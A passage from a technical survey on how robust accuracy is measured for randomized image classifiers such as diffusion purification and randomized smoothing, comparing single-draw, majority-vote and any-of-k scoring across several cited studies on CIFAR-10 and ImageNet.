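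Against some attackers, a small vote works better than a large one. Maho and colleagues tested smoothing on 200 ImageNet photographs against three attacks that see only the returned label, allowing up to 2,000 submissions per image. Smoothing held up better against all three when it used fewer copies. These attacks search for the boundary between two labels by repeatedly halving an interval, and random answers near the boundary mislead the search. The perturbations they needed were at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. Some of that gap is due to the attackers' limited access, since an attacker with a private copy of the network can average out the randomness before submitting anything.

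### The case for scoring the averaged classifier

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argue that a fair test of a random defense has to score the average over all its draws. Their defense passes an image through 1,500 small noisy updates before a standard network classifies it. The updates follow an energy-based model, a network trained to give natural-looking images a low number, called the energy. Each update moves the image towards lower energy. They define the classifier F as the expected logits over all possible runs of this process. F is deterministic, although each run is random. The tester can't compute F exactly but can approximate it as closely as they like by averaging enough runs.

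Hill and colleagues start from how others had tested such defenses, with either one draw or the number that the attack itself used, usually 10 to 30. An image that F classifies correctly can still be misclassified in a small sample. An attack that checks its image after every step has many chances to hit such a sample, and the tester then records a successful attack for an error that is due only to chance. Hill and colleagues found many such images in their experiments, where the predicted label varied from sample to sample when they averaged about 10 draws but was consistently right with about 150.

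The test runs 50 attack steps and uses 15 draws at each step to compute both the gradient and a provisional label. If the provisional label is wrong, the test uses 150 draws to decide whether the attack has succeeded. With five restarts and an attack budget of 8/255, the defense kept 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.1% on clean images. One run over the full test set took about two and a half days on four GPUs.

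The argument is sound for a system that answers from 150 draws, which is how Hill and colleagues define their defense, but not for one that answers from 10. Users of the 10-draw system get wrong answers on the images that flip, even though 150 draws would have classified them correctly. Few operators would choose to use 150 draws, because each answer takes 225,000 updates of the image. Even 150 draws only approximate F, and Hill and colleagues suspect that the leftover randomness caused some of the successes they saw in attacks of several hundred steps.

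### One draw and fifty draws, measured

Du, Hill and colleagues measured the effect of combining draws on 510 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked diffusion purification at a budget of 8/255, with 100 steps and 20 draws per step. Their attack computes the exact gradient through the whole purification process, whereas earlier attacks approximated that gradient to save memory. They saved the attacked images and scored them with one draw and with the averaged logits of 50 draws, then did the same with images from DiffAttack, an earlier and weaker attack.

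| Images | 1 draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.00% | 93.33% |
| Attacked with exact gradients | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Attacked with DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |

Clean accuracy rises because most clean images have a small p. The undefended network scored 95.1% on the same images, so a majority vote over 50 draws recovers most of the accuracy that purification loses.

A majority vote can raise or lower robust accuracy. Let p be the chance that a single draw misclassifies an image. Compared with one draw, a large vote raises expected accuracy by p on each image where p is below one half and lowers it by 1 − p on each image where p is above one half. Suppose a weak attack leaves 60 images with a p of 0.2 and 40 with a p of 0.9. The expected accuracy is 52% with one draw and close to 60% with a large vote. If a stronger attack leaves 40 images with a p of 0.1 and 60 with a p of 0.8,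 accuracy falls from 48% with one draw to about 40% with a large vote. Du and colleagues write that taking more draws "amplifies the majority prediction". That is only roughly true of averaged logits, because a few very confident draws can outweigh the majority.

The drop under the strong attack is 15 images out of 510. Chance can move a single-draw score on that many images by up to about 2 points, so the result for one defense would not be conclusive. But Du and colleagues tested three purification defenses against two versions of their attack at this budget, and accuracy fell with 50 draws in all six cases. The largest drop was from 41.6% to 35.5%.

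The method of attack does not determine whether a majority vote raises or lowers the score. Under an attack using exact gradients and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the diffusion defense scored 70.0% with one draw and 77.7% with 50. Across 17 comparisons of the three defenses on CIFAR-10, every score above 50% at one draw rose at 50 draws, and all but one of the scores below 50% fell.

The number of draws also changes how two attacks compare. On the same saved images, the exact-gradient attack is 9.8 points stronger than DiffAttack when both are scored with one draw, and 18.8 points stronger with 50. Comparing one attack's score at one draw with another's at 50 can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is at either setting.

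Taking a majority vote over several draws makes measured robust accuracy vary less between trials. In three trials on the same 60 images, it ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one draw and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. Voting could not make up for a weak attack. Hill and colleagues reported 54.9% robust accuracy for their energy-based defense with 150 draws, but Du and colleagues attacked a version of it using exact gradients and measured 6.1% with 50 draws.

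For a tester, the extra draws take little time compared with the attack. One attack experiment took Du and colleagues 4.5 days for the energy-based defense and 9 days for the diffusion defense, on workstations with three graphics processors each. Re-scoring a saved image took 27 seconds for the energy-based defense, while repeating the attack took 13 minutes. An operator has to run the extra draws for every answer, whether or not anyone is attacking. The diffusion defense takes 100 denoising steps per draw, so an answer from 50 draws takes 5,000 steps. On these 510 images, using 50 draws raises clean accuracy by 4.3 points but doesn't improve accuracy against a single try with the exact-gradient attack.

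## What happens when the attacker can submit the same input again?

Du and colleagues measured accuracy, with one draw or with 50, while allowing the attacker one try per image. But an attacker who gets the right label back can send the same image again. A deterministic classifier would repeat its first answer, while a random one draws fresh randomness and may return a different label.

### The nag factor

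Lucas and colleagues named this weakness the nag factor, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until the parents give in. Their attacker submits the same input repeatedly to get at least one wrong answer. Because the input never changes, the attacker needs only the returned label, not gradients or class scores. The tries may also come from a group of people. Lucas and colleagues expect this threat where a query takes few resources and carries little risk, and where the reward for success is large.

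An attacker can't always submit the same input again. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes a guarded entrance where a face recognition system checks each visitor and an attacker wears patterned glasses to pass as someone on the entry list. A failed attempt there may lead to arrest, so few attackers get a second try.

Attackers can also repeat an input to gather information. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker probes a randomized defender, sends each probe several times and discards the probes that get inconsistent answers. This filtering raised the attack's success measure by 16.7%. By contrast, the attacker in the nag-factor model has nothing to learn and just resubmits the input until it gets a wrong answer.

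If the system draws new randomness for each try and answers wrongly with probability q, all k answers are right with probability (1 − q)^k. The attacker needs only one wrong answer, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, the same formula as for any-of-k accuracy. An attacker who stops at the first wrong answer needs 1/q tries on average.

| q | Tries for at least an even chance | Success within 10 tries | Success within 100 tries |
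|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 40% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 89% | nearly 100% |

### The fixed-seed comparison

Lucas and colleagues compare the random classifier with a deterministic version of itself. They fix the seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so that it uses the same random numbers for every prediction. They argue that, for any input, the random classifier's chance of answering correctly on every try is never higher than the fixed-seed classifier's accuracy.

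This is wrong for a single image. With a fixed seed, the classifier's answer to that image is either always right or always wrong, so it scores 1 or 0. Suppose q, the chance of a wrong answer on one try, is 0.1. The random classifier then has a 0.35 probability of answering correctly on all ten tries, while the fixed-seed classifier scores 1 with nine seeds out of ten and 0 with the tenth.

The inequality does hold on average over the choice of seed, because the fixed-seed classifier's average score on the image is 1 − q, and (1 − q)^k can't be larger than that. The two are equal when k is 1 or when q is 0 or 1.

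Fixing the seed helps on some images and hurts on others, and these effects tend to cancel out over a test set. But all the images share one seed, so the errors may be correlated. Suppose a system uses a perfect network for 99% of its answers and a broken one, wrong on every image, for the other 1%. Its any-of-10 accuracy is about 90%. If the operator fixes the seed, the system scores 100% with probability 0.99 and 0% with probability 0.01. The average is 99%, as the inequality predicts, but an unlucky seed makes the system much less accurate than it was before. A test before deployment would reveal this immediately.

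The argument also assumes that both versions receive the same images. An attacker who knows the fixed seed could tailor the perturbation to it. Lucas and colleagues test this case in separate experiments.

### From one image to a test set

The formula (1 − q)^k applies to one image at a time. Suppose a test set has two images, with q values of 0 and 0.2. The first always survives ten tries and the second survives with probability 0.11, so any-of-10 accuracy is 55%. Applying the formula to the average q of 0.1 gives only 35%.

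The error always goes in this direction. For k above 1, the graph of u^k between 0 and 1 curves upward, so the average of its values at several points is never lower than its value at their average. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives:

average of (1 − q)^k ≥ (1 − average q)^k

This is the lower limit on any-of-k accuracy from the comparison of classifiers A and B, and B reaches it because all its images have the same q. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues measured an expected accuracy of 91.0% for diffusion purification. This implies an any-of-10 accuracy of at least 39%, and they measured 76.6%.

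As k grows, any-of-k accuracy falls towards the share of images with a q of 0, because (1 − q)^k stays at 1 for those images and shrinks towards 0 for all others. Suppose that 70% of images have a q of 0, 20% have a q of 0.05 and 10% have a q of 0.5. Accuracy is then 94% with one try, 82% with ten, 71.5% with 50 and 70% with 1,000. Each further try lowers accuracy by less than the one before it, because the most fragile images fail early and the remaining ones are less likely to fail.

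The source of the randomness determines where the score levels off. For a randomized ensemble, the level is the share of images that every member classifies correctly. For the resizing defense of Xie and colleagues, it is the share that the network classifies correctly under all 12,528 patterns. Gaussian noise can in theory turn any picture into any other with some minute probability, so q is never exactly 0 and the score would eventually reach zero. In practice, if q is one in a billion for an image, a million tries will all fail 99.9% of the time. The curve for a noisy classifier therefore also flattens, at roughly the share of images whose q is far below 1/k.

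Even with an unlucky fixed seed, the classifier's accuracy can't fall below this level, because an image with a q of 0 is classified correctly under every seed, apart from a set of seeds with probability zero. A fixed-seed classifier can score lower than the random one does after ten tries, as in the example with the broken network, but not lower than the random one does after unlimited tries on the same images.

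### Repeated tries against randomized smoothing

Lucas and colleagues tested their argument on randomized smoothing with CIFAR-10 test images. They used a network trained on noisy images to classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They then shuffled the labels, split them into groups of n and took the most common label in each group. Each of these is one answer from a system that votes over n draws. With n = 100, each image has 1,000 answers, and the share of wrong ones is an estimate of q. This let them calculate accuracy for any number of tries without running the network again. The fixed-seed version reuses one set of noise, so for each n it has a single answer per image.

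The random version was less accurate than the fixed-seed one at every vote size tested, including the published setting of n = 100. At that setting, the fixed-seed version's accuracy stays constant as the number of tries grows, while the random version's accuracy keeps falling. Smaller votes give more variable answers, so an attacker who keeps trying has more to exploit.

The loss from repeated submissions comes from images on which the draws are almost evenly divided. With two classes and a majority vote of 101 draws, an image that a single draw misclassifies 40% of the time is classified correctly on all ten tries about 80% of the time. If a single draw misclassifies it 45% of the time, that falls to 17%. A random classifier with few almost evenly divided images would lose little.

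The experiment used a plain vote. If it had allowed the abstentions that Cohen and colleagues recommend, an attacker who kept submitting a borderline image would mostly have received no prediction.

Lucas and colleagues call the score "robust accuracy", but their account of this experiment has no step that perturbs the images. The falling curve therefore appears to show the effect of repeatedly submitting ordinary photographs. It is good evidence that repetition alone produces errors, but it doesn't show how much worse the errors become when an attacker also alters the image.

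### Does a random miss count as an attack?

Suppose a random classifier gets each unaltered image wrong 5% of the time. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 40%. An any-of-10 rule therefore counts about 40% of the images as failures even without an attack. A deterministic classifier that gets 95% of the images right would still score 95% under the same rule.

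One view is that a tester should not count failures caused only by the classifier's randomness as successful attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used a scoring rule that could count them. Its classifier adds noise to an inner layer of the network, takes a vote over 100 draws of the noise and rejects the image if the winning label has too few votes. The paper ran six attacks on every image and counted the image as robust only if the classifier accepted it and labeled it correctly under all six. If the noise were redrawn for each attack, this rule would give the attacker six tries. A clean image that the classifier rejects 10% of the time would then have a 47% chance of being rejected at least once, even if none of the attacks had any effect. A tester could prevent this by using the same noise for all six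 attacks.

Attacks that check their progress can count many more random misses. If a 100-step attack gets a label after every step, an image whose q stays at 0.05 throughout will be misclassified at least once 99% of the time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports such an attack on diffusion purification, starting from 64 images that the system classified correctly. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the 100 steps and was 21.9%, or 14 images, at its lowest. The worst-case accuracy was lower still, at 14.1%, or nine images, so at least five of those 14 images must have been counted as failures because they were misclassified at another step. Hill and colleagues scored the average over all draws because of misses like these.

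Random misclassifications during an attack can also make a defense look stronger than it is. AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, runs several attacks and keeps one version of each image as the final adversarial example. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that the code accepts a version as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once. Against a random classifier, that version may have a q of only 0.1, so the classifier will probably label it correctly when the tester submits it again. The paper proposes evaluating each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy, which lowered the measured accuracy by up to 10 points.

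Du and colleagues avoid both errors by classifying the saved images again, with fresh randomness, after the search has ended, so a chance misclassification during the search doesn't count as a success. For the DiffAttack images, this gave a substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported from the attack itself. It doesn't settle the larger disagreement, because an image with a true q of 0.05 will still be misclassified at least once in ten fresh tries 40% of the time.

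The opposing response is that the operator suffers the same harm whatever caused the miss. Wang and colleagues give the example of a login, where an attacker needs only one success. Kassis and colleagues add that spammers and phishers can retry as often as they like. If a filter misses an unaltered spam message 5% of the time, a spammer who sends ten copies has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, without any knowledge of adversarial examples. The tries needn't be deliberate. If 10,000 people upload the same banned picture and q is 0.001, about ten copies will get past the filter.

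How much a random miss helps an attacker depends on how many wrong answers the attacker needs. Goodfellow considers an attacker who wants as many wrong answers as possible, on any input. If the classifier is deterministic and has a 2% error rate, this attacker finds a mistake after about 50 submissions and then repeats it, so the error rate over 10,000 submissions is 99.5%. Against a random classifier, the mistake may not recur, and repeating an input produces errors only at that input's own rate, q.

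This measure reverses the ranking of the two earlier classifiers. The attacker soon finds one of the images on which classifier A always fails, and the error rate then approaches 100%. Classifier B has no such image, so its error rate stays at 10%. But B keeps this advantage only if it has no input with a high q. Goodfellow points out that if the most frequent label for even one input is wrong, the attacker can keep submitting that input and get errors more than half the time. An attacker with a private copy of the system can look for such an input before submitting anything.

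If an attacker needs only one success, excluding random misses from the score would hide failures that users will experience. But including them makes the score a poor measure of the perturbation's effect. A tester can include them and also report how many there are.

### Scoring clean images by the same rule

The remedy is to give the unaltered images the same number of tries as the attacked ones and to report both accuracies. Otherwise, a tester may attribute errors to the perturbation that it did not cause. Suppose every image has a q of 0.05 and the attack fails to raise it. A tester who compares clean accuracy on one try with attacked accuracy over ten will report a drop from 95% to 60%. Applying the any-of-10 rule to both sets gives 60% for each, which correctly shows that the perturbation had no effect.

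Two systems can also have the same score under attack for different reasons. Suppose system C is random and answers from a single draw. Its q is the same on every image, 0.05 before the attack and 0.07 after it. System D is deterministic and classifies 95% of the clean images and 48% of the attacked ones correctly.

| Accuracy | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, one try | 95% | 95% |
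| Clean images, ten tries | 60% | 95% |
| Attacked images, one try | 93% | 48% |
| Attacked images, ten tries | 48% | 48% |

An attacker with ten tries does equally well against both systems, but the systems need different repairs. If there are two classes, a vote over 11 draws would reduce C's q under attack to about 0.00004 and raise its any-of-10 accuracy to nearly 100%. Voting would not help D, which needs a network that resists the perturbation. The operators can work out which repair they need from the clean score over ten tries, but not from the attacked score alone.

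The clean and attacked tests must differ only in the perturbation, so both need the same number of tries, the same number of draws per answer and fresh randomness for each answer. Wang and colleagues do this and report expected and any-of-10 accuracy for clean images alongside their attack results.

Starting only from images that the classifier gets right, as some testers do, doesn't account for repeated tries, because one correct answer shows only that the image passed once. An image with a q of 0.05 passes this filter 95% of the time, and then still has a 40% chance of failing within ten further tries. Requiring ten correct answers in a row removes more of the fragile images, but the score then leaves out images that an attacker could still submit to the deployed system.

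The gap between the clean and attacked scores depends heavily on k. For system C, it is 2 points with one try and 11.5 points with ten. With 50 tries it shrinks to 5 points, because repetition alone has already reduced clean accuracy to 8%, so the perturbation can lower it by at most 8 more points. A tester who published only the gap would make the attack on C look weaker at 50 tries than at ten, although the attacker's success rate rises from 52% to 97%.

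## How far does the choice of rule move measured robustness?

The best evidence comes from diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, because several groups have attacked the same defenses in this setting and scored them by more than one rule. A score also depends on the attack, the classifier behind the purifier and the test images, so only a comparison within one study, using one attack, isolates the effect of the rule.

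### The 70.64% first reported for DiffPure

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for their purification defense, DiffPure. They attacked it with AutoAttack, then purified and classified each finished image once. The accuracy was high both because the attack was weak and because the attacker had only one try per image.

The attack was weak because its gradients were inaccurate. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The method is exact in theory, but its numerical errors add up. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked through a purification with few enough steps for the gradient to fit in memory. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the gradient from fewer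 steps. Both were scored the same way, so the 27.5-point difference comes from the gradient.

Kassis and colleagues fixed several errors in earlier code for exact gradients, which reduced DiffPure's one-draw score to 48.05%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* had reported 62.11%, also with exact gradients and one-draw scoring. The better gradients therefore account for most or all of the 14-point drop, although the test images may have differed.

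DiffAttack had already reached 46.88%, lower than Kassis and colleagues' 48.05%. Kassis and colleagues conclude that their attack is slightly stronger than Lee and Kim's, which they list at 48.28%, but that figure is Lee and Kim's mean plus one standard deviation. The mean is lower than 48.05%. Du and colleagues later measured 45.69% with one draw. All four attacks used WideResNet-28-10 classifiers, and their estimates of DiffPure's expected accuracy fall between 45% and 49%, about 23 points below the original claim.

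None of these scores allows for a second try. Wang and colleagues measured both effects in one study, with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. They attacked DiffPure with the adjoint gradient and with their own attack, DiffHammer, and collected ten answers for each image:

| Attack on DiffPure | Expected accuracy | Any-of-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint gradient | 58.61% | 32.03% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

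Measured robustness falls 36 points in total, from 58.61% to 22.66%. If the attack is changed first and then the rule, the attack accounts for 16 points and the rule for 20. If the rule is changed first, it accounts for 27 points and the attack for only 9. The two effects overlap because any-of-10 already counts an image as lost when a weak attack fools the classifier on a few draws, so a stronger attack on that image cannot lower the score further.

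### One try against ten

Wang and colleagues tested three purifiers on 512 images. GDMP purifies an image four times and steers each round towards the input image. LM (likelihood maximization) adjusts the image in five steps so that the diffusion model can denoise it with less error. Unlike EOT, DiffHammer looks for the group of draws that a single perturbation can fool and gives their gradients more weight, because gradients from the other draws can cancel them out.

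| Defense | Clean, expected | Clean, any-of-10 | Attacked, expected | Attacked, any-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.98% | 76.56% | 42.54% | 22.66% |
| GDMP | 93.26% | 83.79% | 41.64% | 27.54% |
| LM | 87.77% | 74.61% | 16.15% | 8.01% |

Under attack, ten tries lower the score by 20 points for DiffPure, 14 for GDMP and 8 for LM. On clean images, they lower it by 14, 9 and 13 points, respectively. LM loses more on clean images than on attacked ones because the attack has already removed most of its accuracy.

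The rule also changes the ranking. DiffPure is 0.9 points ahead of GDMP on expected accuracy and 4.9 points behind on any-of-10. The 0.9-point difference is well within sampling error for 512 images. The 4.9-point difference is a little under two standard errors, so GDMP's advantage against a persistent attacker is likely but not certain.

If every attacked image had the same chance of being classified correctly on each draw, DiffPure's any-of-10 accuracy would be 0.02%. The measured value is 22.66%, about midway between that and the upper limit, the expected accuracy of 42.54%, so the failures are concentrated on some images. DiffPure gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 46.3% of the images. Together with the scores, this implies that it was always right on about 23% of images, always wrong on 31%, and right on about 43% of draws for the mixed images, which are the only ones the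 two rules score differently.

Weaker attacks leave more mixed images, so the choice of rule matters more. BPDA, an attack that ignores the purifier when it computes the gradient, left DiffPure with 70.74% expected accuracy and 36.72% any-of-10 accuracy, a gap of 34 points. PGD with EOT left 52.73% and 31.05%, a gap of 22. A purifier that has faced only a weak attack can therefore look robust by the average and fragile after ten tries. (Kassis and colleagues copied the any-of-10 scores for PGD into their own comparison but swapped those of DiffPure and GDMP.)

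Wang and colleagues scored every step of a single attack by both rules instead of optimizing a separate attack for each. This is reasonable because the attack tries to raise q, and a higher q lowers both scores. But they restarted the attack only on images where it succeeded less than 50% of the time. An image with a q of 0.5 is misclassified at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, but it still contributes half its share to expected accuracy, and another restart might have removed that half. The expected scores may therefore be a little high, and the gap between the rules a little wide.

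Their algorithm also returns the lowest score over all the attack steps. Each score uses only ten draws per image, so the lowest is usually below what fresh draws would give. This lowers both scores, but the clean scores are not lowered in the same way.

### Other data and a partial vote

The size of the gap depends on the data. Wang and colleagues also attacked DiffPure at 4/255 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten easily distinguished classes:

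| Data | Clean, expected | Clean, any-of-10 | Attacked, expected | Attacked, any-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.98% | 76.56% | 66.62% | 35.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.18% | 26.52% | 27.83% | 4.69% |
| ImageNette | 97.03% | 95.31% | 38.36% | 31.25% |

The choice of rule changes the score under attack by 7 points on ImageNette and by 31 points on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Purification rarely causes random errors on ImageNette, where 95% of clean photographs are classified correctly on all ten draws, and the attack tends to fool either nearly all draws of a photograph or none. On CIFAR-100, requiring every repeated draw to be correct halves accuracy even without an attack. The classifiers and diffusion models also differ between these data sets, so the number of classes may not be the only cause of these differences.

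A majority vote over only part of the randomness does not remove the gap between expected and any-of-10 accuracy. DiffSmooth adds noise to an image, removes it in a single denoising step, and then takes a majority vote over small random changes to the cleaned image. The vote averages out those small changes but not the initial noise, so the system's answer can still change between runs. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Wang and colleagues measured 63.18% expected accuracy and 42.58% any-of-10 accuracy. A second system with less noise scored 45.29% and 10.16% at a budget of 1.0, but its any-of-10 accuracy was only 42.19% even on clean images.

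### Purification in front of a robust network

An adversarially trained network is deterministic, but placing a purifier in front of it makes its predictions random. Wang and colleagues did this with two such networks, named AWP and TRADES after their training methods, and ran four attacks on each combination. For each rule, the table gives the lowest score across the four attacks.

| System | Expected accuracy | Any-of-10 accuracy |
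|---|---|---|
| AWP alone | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| AWP with DiffPure | 51.8% | 35.2% |
| AWP with GDMP | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| AWP with LM | 56.5% | 40.4% |
| TRADES alone | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| TRADES with DiffPure | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| TRADES with GDMP | 51.6% | 41.4% |
| TRADES with LM | 53.1% | 39.3% |

The purifier lowers expected accuracy by 0 to 8 points, which an operator might accept in the hope of stopping other kinds of attack. It lowers any-of-10 accuracy by 12 to 25 points. This is the clearest case in which the rule changes a decision, because the operator could simply remove the purifier.

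The average drop in accuracy is not always small. When Lee and Kim put a purifier in front of a stronger adversarially trained network, accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% with a moderate amount of purification noise and to 52.97% with more.

### Ten tries against a vote of ten

Kassis and colleagues compared any-of-10 accuracy with a majority vote over ten draws. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images, WideResNet-70-16 and up to 100 steps of AutoAttack. The exact-gradient rows use the group's corrected gradients.

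| Defense and attack | Any-of-10 accuracy | Vote over ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, exact gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| GDMP, exact gradients | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |

With exact gradients, measured robustness under the vote is 22 points higher for DiffPure and 10 points higher for GDMP, both well beyond sampling error. These gaps compare two different systems, rather than two ways of scoring the same one. DiffPure's 17.19% is for a system that answers from one draw and gives the attacker ten tries, while its 39.45% is for a system that does ten times the computation per answer and gives the attacker one try. Kassis and colleagues do not report how the voting system would perform if the attacker could submit the image again.

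The clean accuracy they list beside the any-of-10 scores, 89.06% for DiffPure, also comes from a single draw. Measurements by Wang and colleagues on the same type of classifier suggest that ten tries would lower it to about 77%. Repeated tries on unaltered images would then account for roughly 12 points of the apparent fall from 89.06% to 17.19%.

The attack stops as soon as it succeeds, which affects the two rules differently. Under any-of-10, it checks ten draws at every step and succeeds if any is wrong, so an image has to survive up to 1,000 draws. If the image's q stays at 0.001 throughout, it will fail during the attack 63% of the time, whereas ten draws on the finished image would include a wrong one only 1% of the time. The any-of-10 score of 17.19% is therefore harsher than the rule's name suggests.

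Under the voted score, an attack succeeds when the majority is wrong. Kassis and colleagues describe a rule-dependent stopping test only for a different attack, discussed below, but AutoAttack needs a similar test to stop on success under both rules. In both cases, AutoAttack used its ordinary search, which followed the average gradient and did not specifically push the draws towards a single wrong label. An attack built for the vote might therefore lower the 39.45% further.

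The stopping rule probably also explains why larger votes scored better. With 128 draws instead of ten, the voted score rose from 39.45% to 47.72% for DiffPure and from 16.80% to 32.81% for GDMP. By contrast, Du and colleagues, who scored saved images after the attack had ended, found that more draws usually lowered scores that were below 50%. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, each draw on an image has a 0.3 chance of being wrong throughout the attack. More than half of ten draws are wrong 4.7% of the time, so over 100 steps the attack will almost certainly see a wrong vote and stop. With 128 draws it almost never will, so the larger vote scores higher even if the final perturbation is no weaker.

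Lee and Kim combined up to 40 purification runs and scored the result after the attack. Clean accuracy rose by 8 points at their higher noise setting, and robust accuracy stayed about the same. This supports the view that much of the gain from larger votes in the other study came from its stopping rule.

A one-draw score from the same runs would help separate these effects. Kassis and colleagues list one-draw scores of 35.16% for DiffPure and 8.59% for GDMP, but their paper also gives the same two figures for a shorter attack that counted an image as lost if any of 20 final draws was wrong. One pair is probably a copy of the other, so neither is a safe baseline.

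### When the attack matters more than the rule

On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 and eight draws per image. Across two purifiers and two classifiers, any-of-8 accuracy ranged from 12.11% to 21.09% and voted accuracy from 29.69% to 32.83%. Voted accuracy was 12 to 18 points higher, a gap similar to the one on CIFAR-10.

They also tested MimicDiffusion, a defense that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input image only as a guide. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10. An attacker can influence the output only through this guidance, which standard software ignores when it computes gradients. With the guidance included in the gradients and 128 draws per image, voted accuracy was 25.78% with one classifier and 27.73% with another. Any-of-128 accuracy was 2.73% and 4.3%. The choice of rule changes the score by about 23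 points, but even voted accuracy, the more lenient score, is about 65 points below the original claim.

The scoring rules give nearly the same result when the attack is strong enough. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that changes an image smoothly over broad areas, where purification noise is less effective at hiding the change. On CIFAR-10, it left DiffPure and GDMP with at most 3.13% accuracy under a majority vote over 128 draws, so giving the attacker more tries could lower the score only slightly. The attack is bounded by a measure of visual similarity instead of the largest pixel change, so these results are not comparable with scores at 8/255.

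All of these measurements concern purifiers that clean images. The three studies that compared rules or numbers of draws did not measure any-of-k accuracy under attack for randomized ensembles, random transformations or noise inside a network, where the gap could be quite different. In an ensemble of two equally likely networks, for example, q can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Kassis and colleagues expect purifiers for speech and video to have the same weakness but did not test any.

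The test sets are small because the attacks are slow. Wang and colleagues used 512 images for each CIFAR data set and Kassis and colleagues used 256, without error bars. Samples of this size can show a gap of 20 points between rules, but they can't rank two defenses that differ by 2 points. None of the studies scored the same attacked images by all three rules.

### What recent purification papers report

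Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary in how clearly they define their scores. Kassis and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) give formulas for any-of-N and voted accuracy. Du and colleagues state the number of draws beside each score but report no score for repeated tries.

Papers that propose new purifiers often use the general term "robust accuracy". *AMRM-Pure* (2026) defines it as accuracy on adversarial examples and pairs it with accuracy on clean ones. For a random purifier, this definition doesn't specify how many random draws determine each prediction or how many tries the attacker gets. The paper uses AutoAttack so that its results can be compared with those of adversarial training, but it cites three studies that found AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defenses.

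*NADD* (2026) reports a lead of nearly 3 points over an earlier purifier under BPDA with EOT. For DiffPure, Wang and colleagues found a 34-point difference between the two rules under BPDA. A 3-point lead is therefore meaningful only if both scores use the same rule, and even then it would be little evidence of greater robustness to ten tries.

A deterministic purifier would avoid the problem. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 67.9% for its own purifier under an ℓ∞ attack labeled "det", and 37.65% to 47.7% for three random purifiers under BPDA with 20 draws per step. If the label means that the purifier is deterministic, the comparison understates its advantage against an attacker who keeps trying. But PurSAMERE's purifier and the random ones faced different attacks, and BPDA was the weakest of the four main attacks that Wang and colleagues ran.

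In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) purify an image by combining denoised versions of it at several noise levels. They use 20 draws both to attack the purifier and to evaluate it, and they do the same for the rival methods they re-implemented. They note that an earlier method had used more draws for the defense than for the attack. In the main text, they do not specify how they combine the 20 draws into one score, and they report no any-of-k accuracy. Their comparison also includes methods they did not re-implement, such as DiffPure at 51.25%, whose scores may be based on a different number of draws.

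Their results also show that the score depends heavily on the attack. The two-level version of TARO scored 88.27% under PGD with 20 draws and a one-step approximation of the gradient. It scored 71.09% on 128 images under AutoAttack with the gradient of the full purification process.

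## How many draws does a reliable score need?

A tester can't observe a noisy classifier's q directly and has to estimate it from a sample of answers. Lucas and colleagues name randomness as a leading reason why robustness is hard to evaluate. The number of answers needed depends on the claim. One answer per image is enough to estimate expected accuracy over a large test set. Measuring any-of-k accuracy takes at least k answers per image, and supporting a claim about a single image can take thousands. More answers don't help if the tester misuses them, for example by counting chance misses as successful attacks.

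### Several attacks on the same image

Testers usually run several attacks on each image, each from several random starting points (restarts). They count the classifier as wrong on that image if any run ends in a wrong answer. With a random classifier, each run adds another chance of a wrong answer by luck, as in the earlier example of six attacks on each image.

Suppose a tester runs four attacks with five restarts each and checks the result of every run once. If an image has a q of 0.05 and none of the attacks raises it, there is a 64% chance that the classifier will get the image wrong in at least one of the 20 checks. The tester has in effect measured any-of-20 accuracy.

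| Checks per image | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 20 (once per run) | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 2,000 (after each of 100 steps in 20 runs) | 86% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Any-of-20 accuracy is a sensible score if the real attacker gets 20 tries, but here the number of tries comes from the tester's settings. Adding a fifth attack raises the failure rate in the example from 64% to 72%, even if the new attack does nothing. Two papers that use different numbers of restarts therefore score their defenses differently, although both may call the result "robust accuracy". A tester can avoid this by scoring saved images after all the attacks have ended, as Du and colleagues do, with a number of tries chosen in advance.

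### Stopping at the first wrong answer

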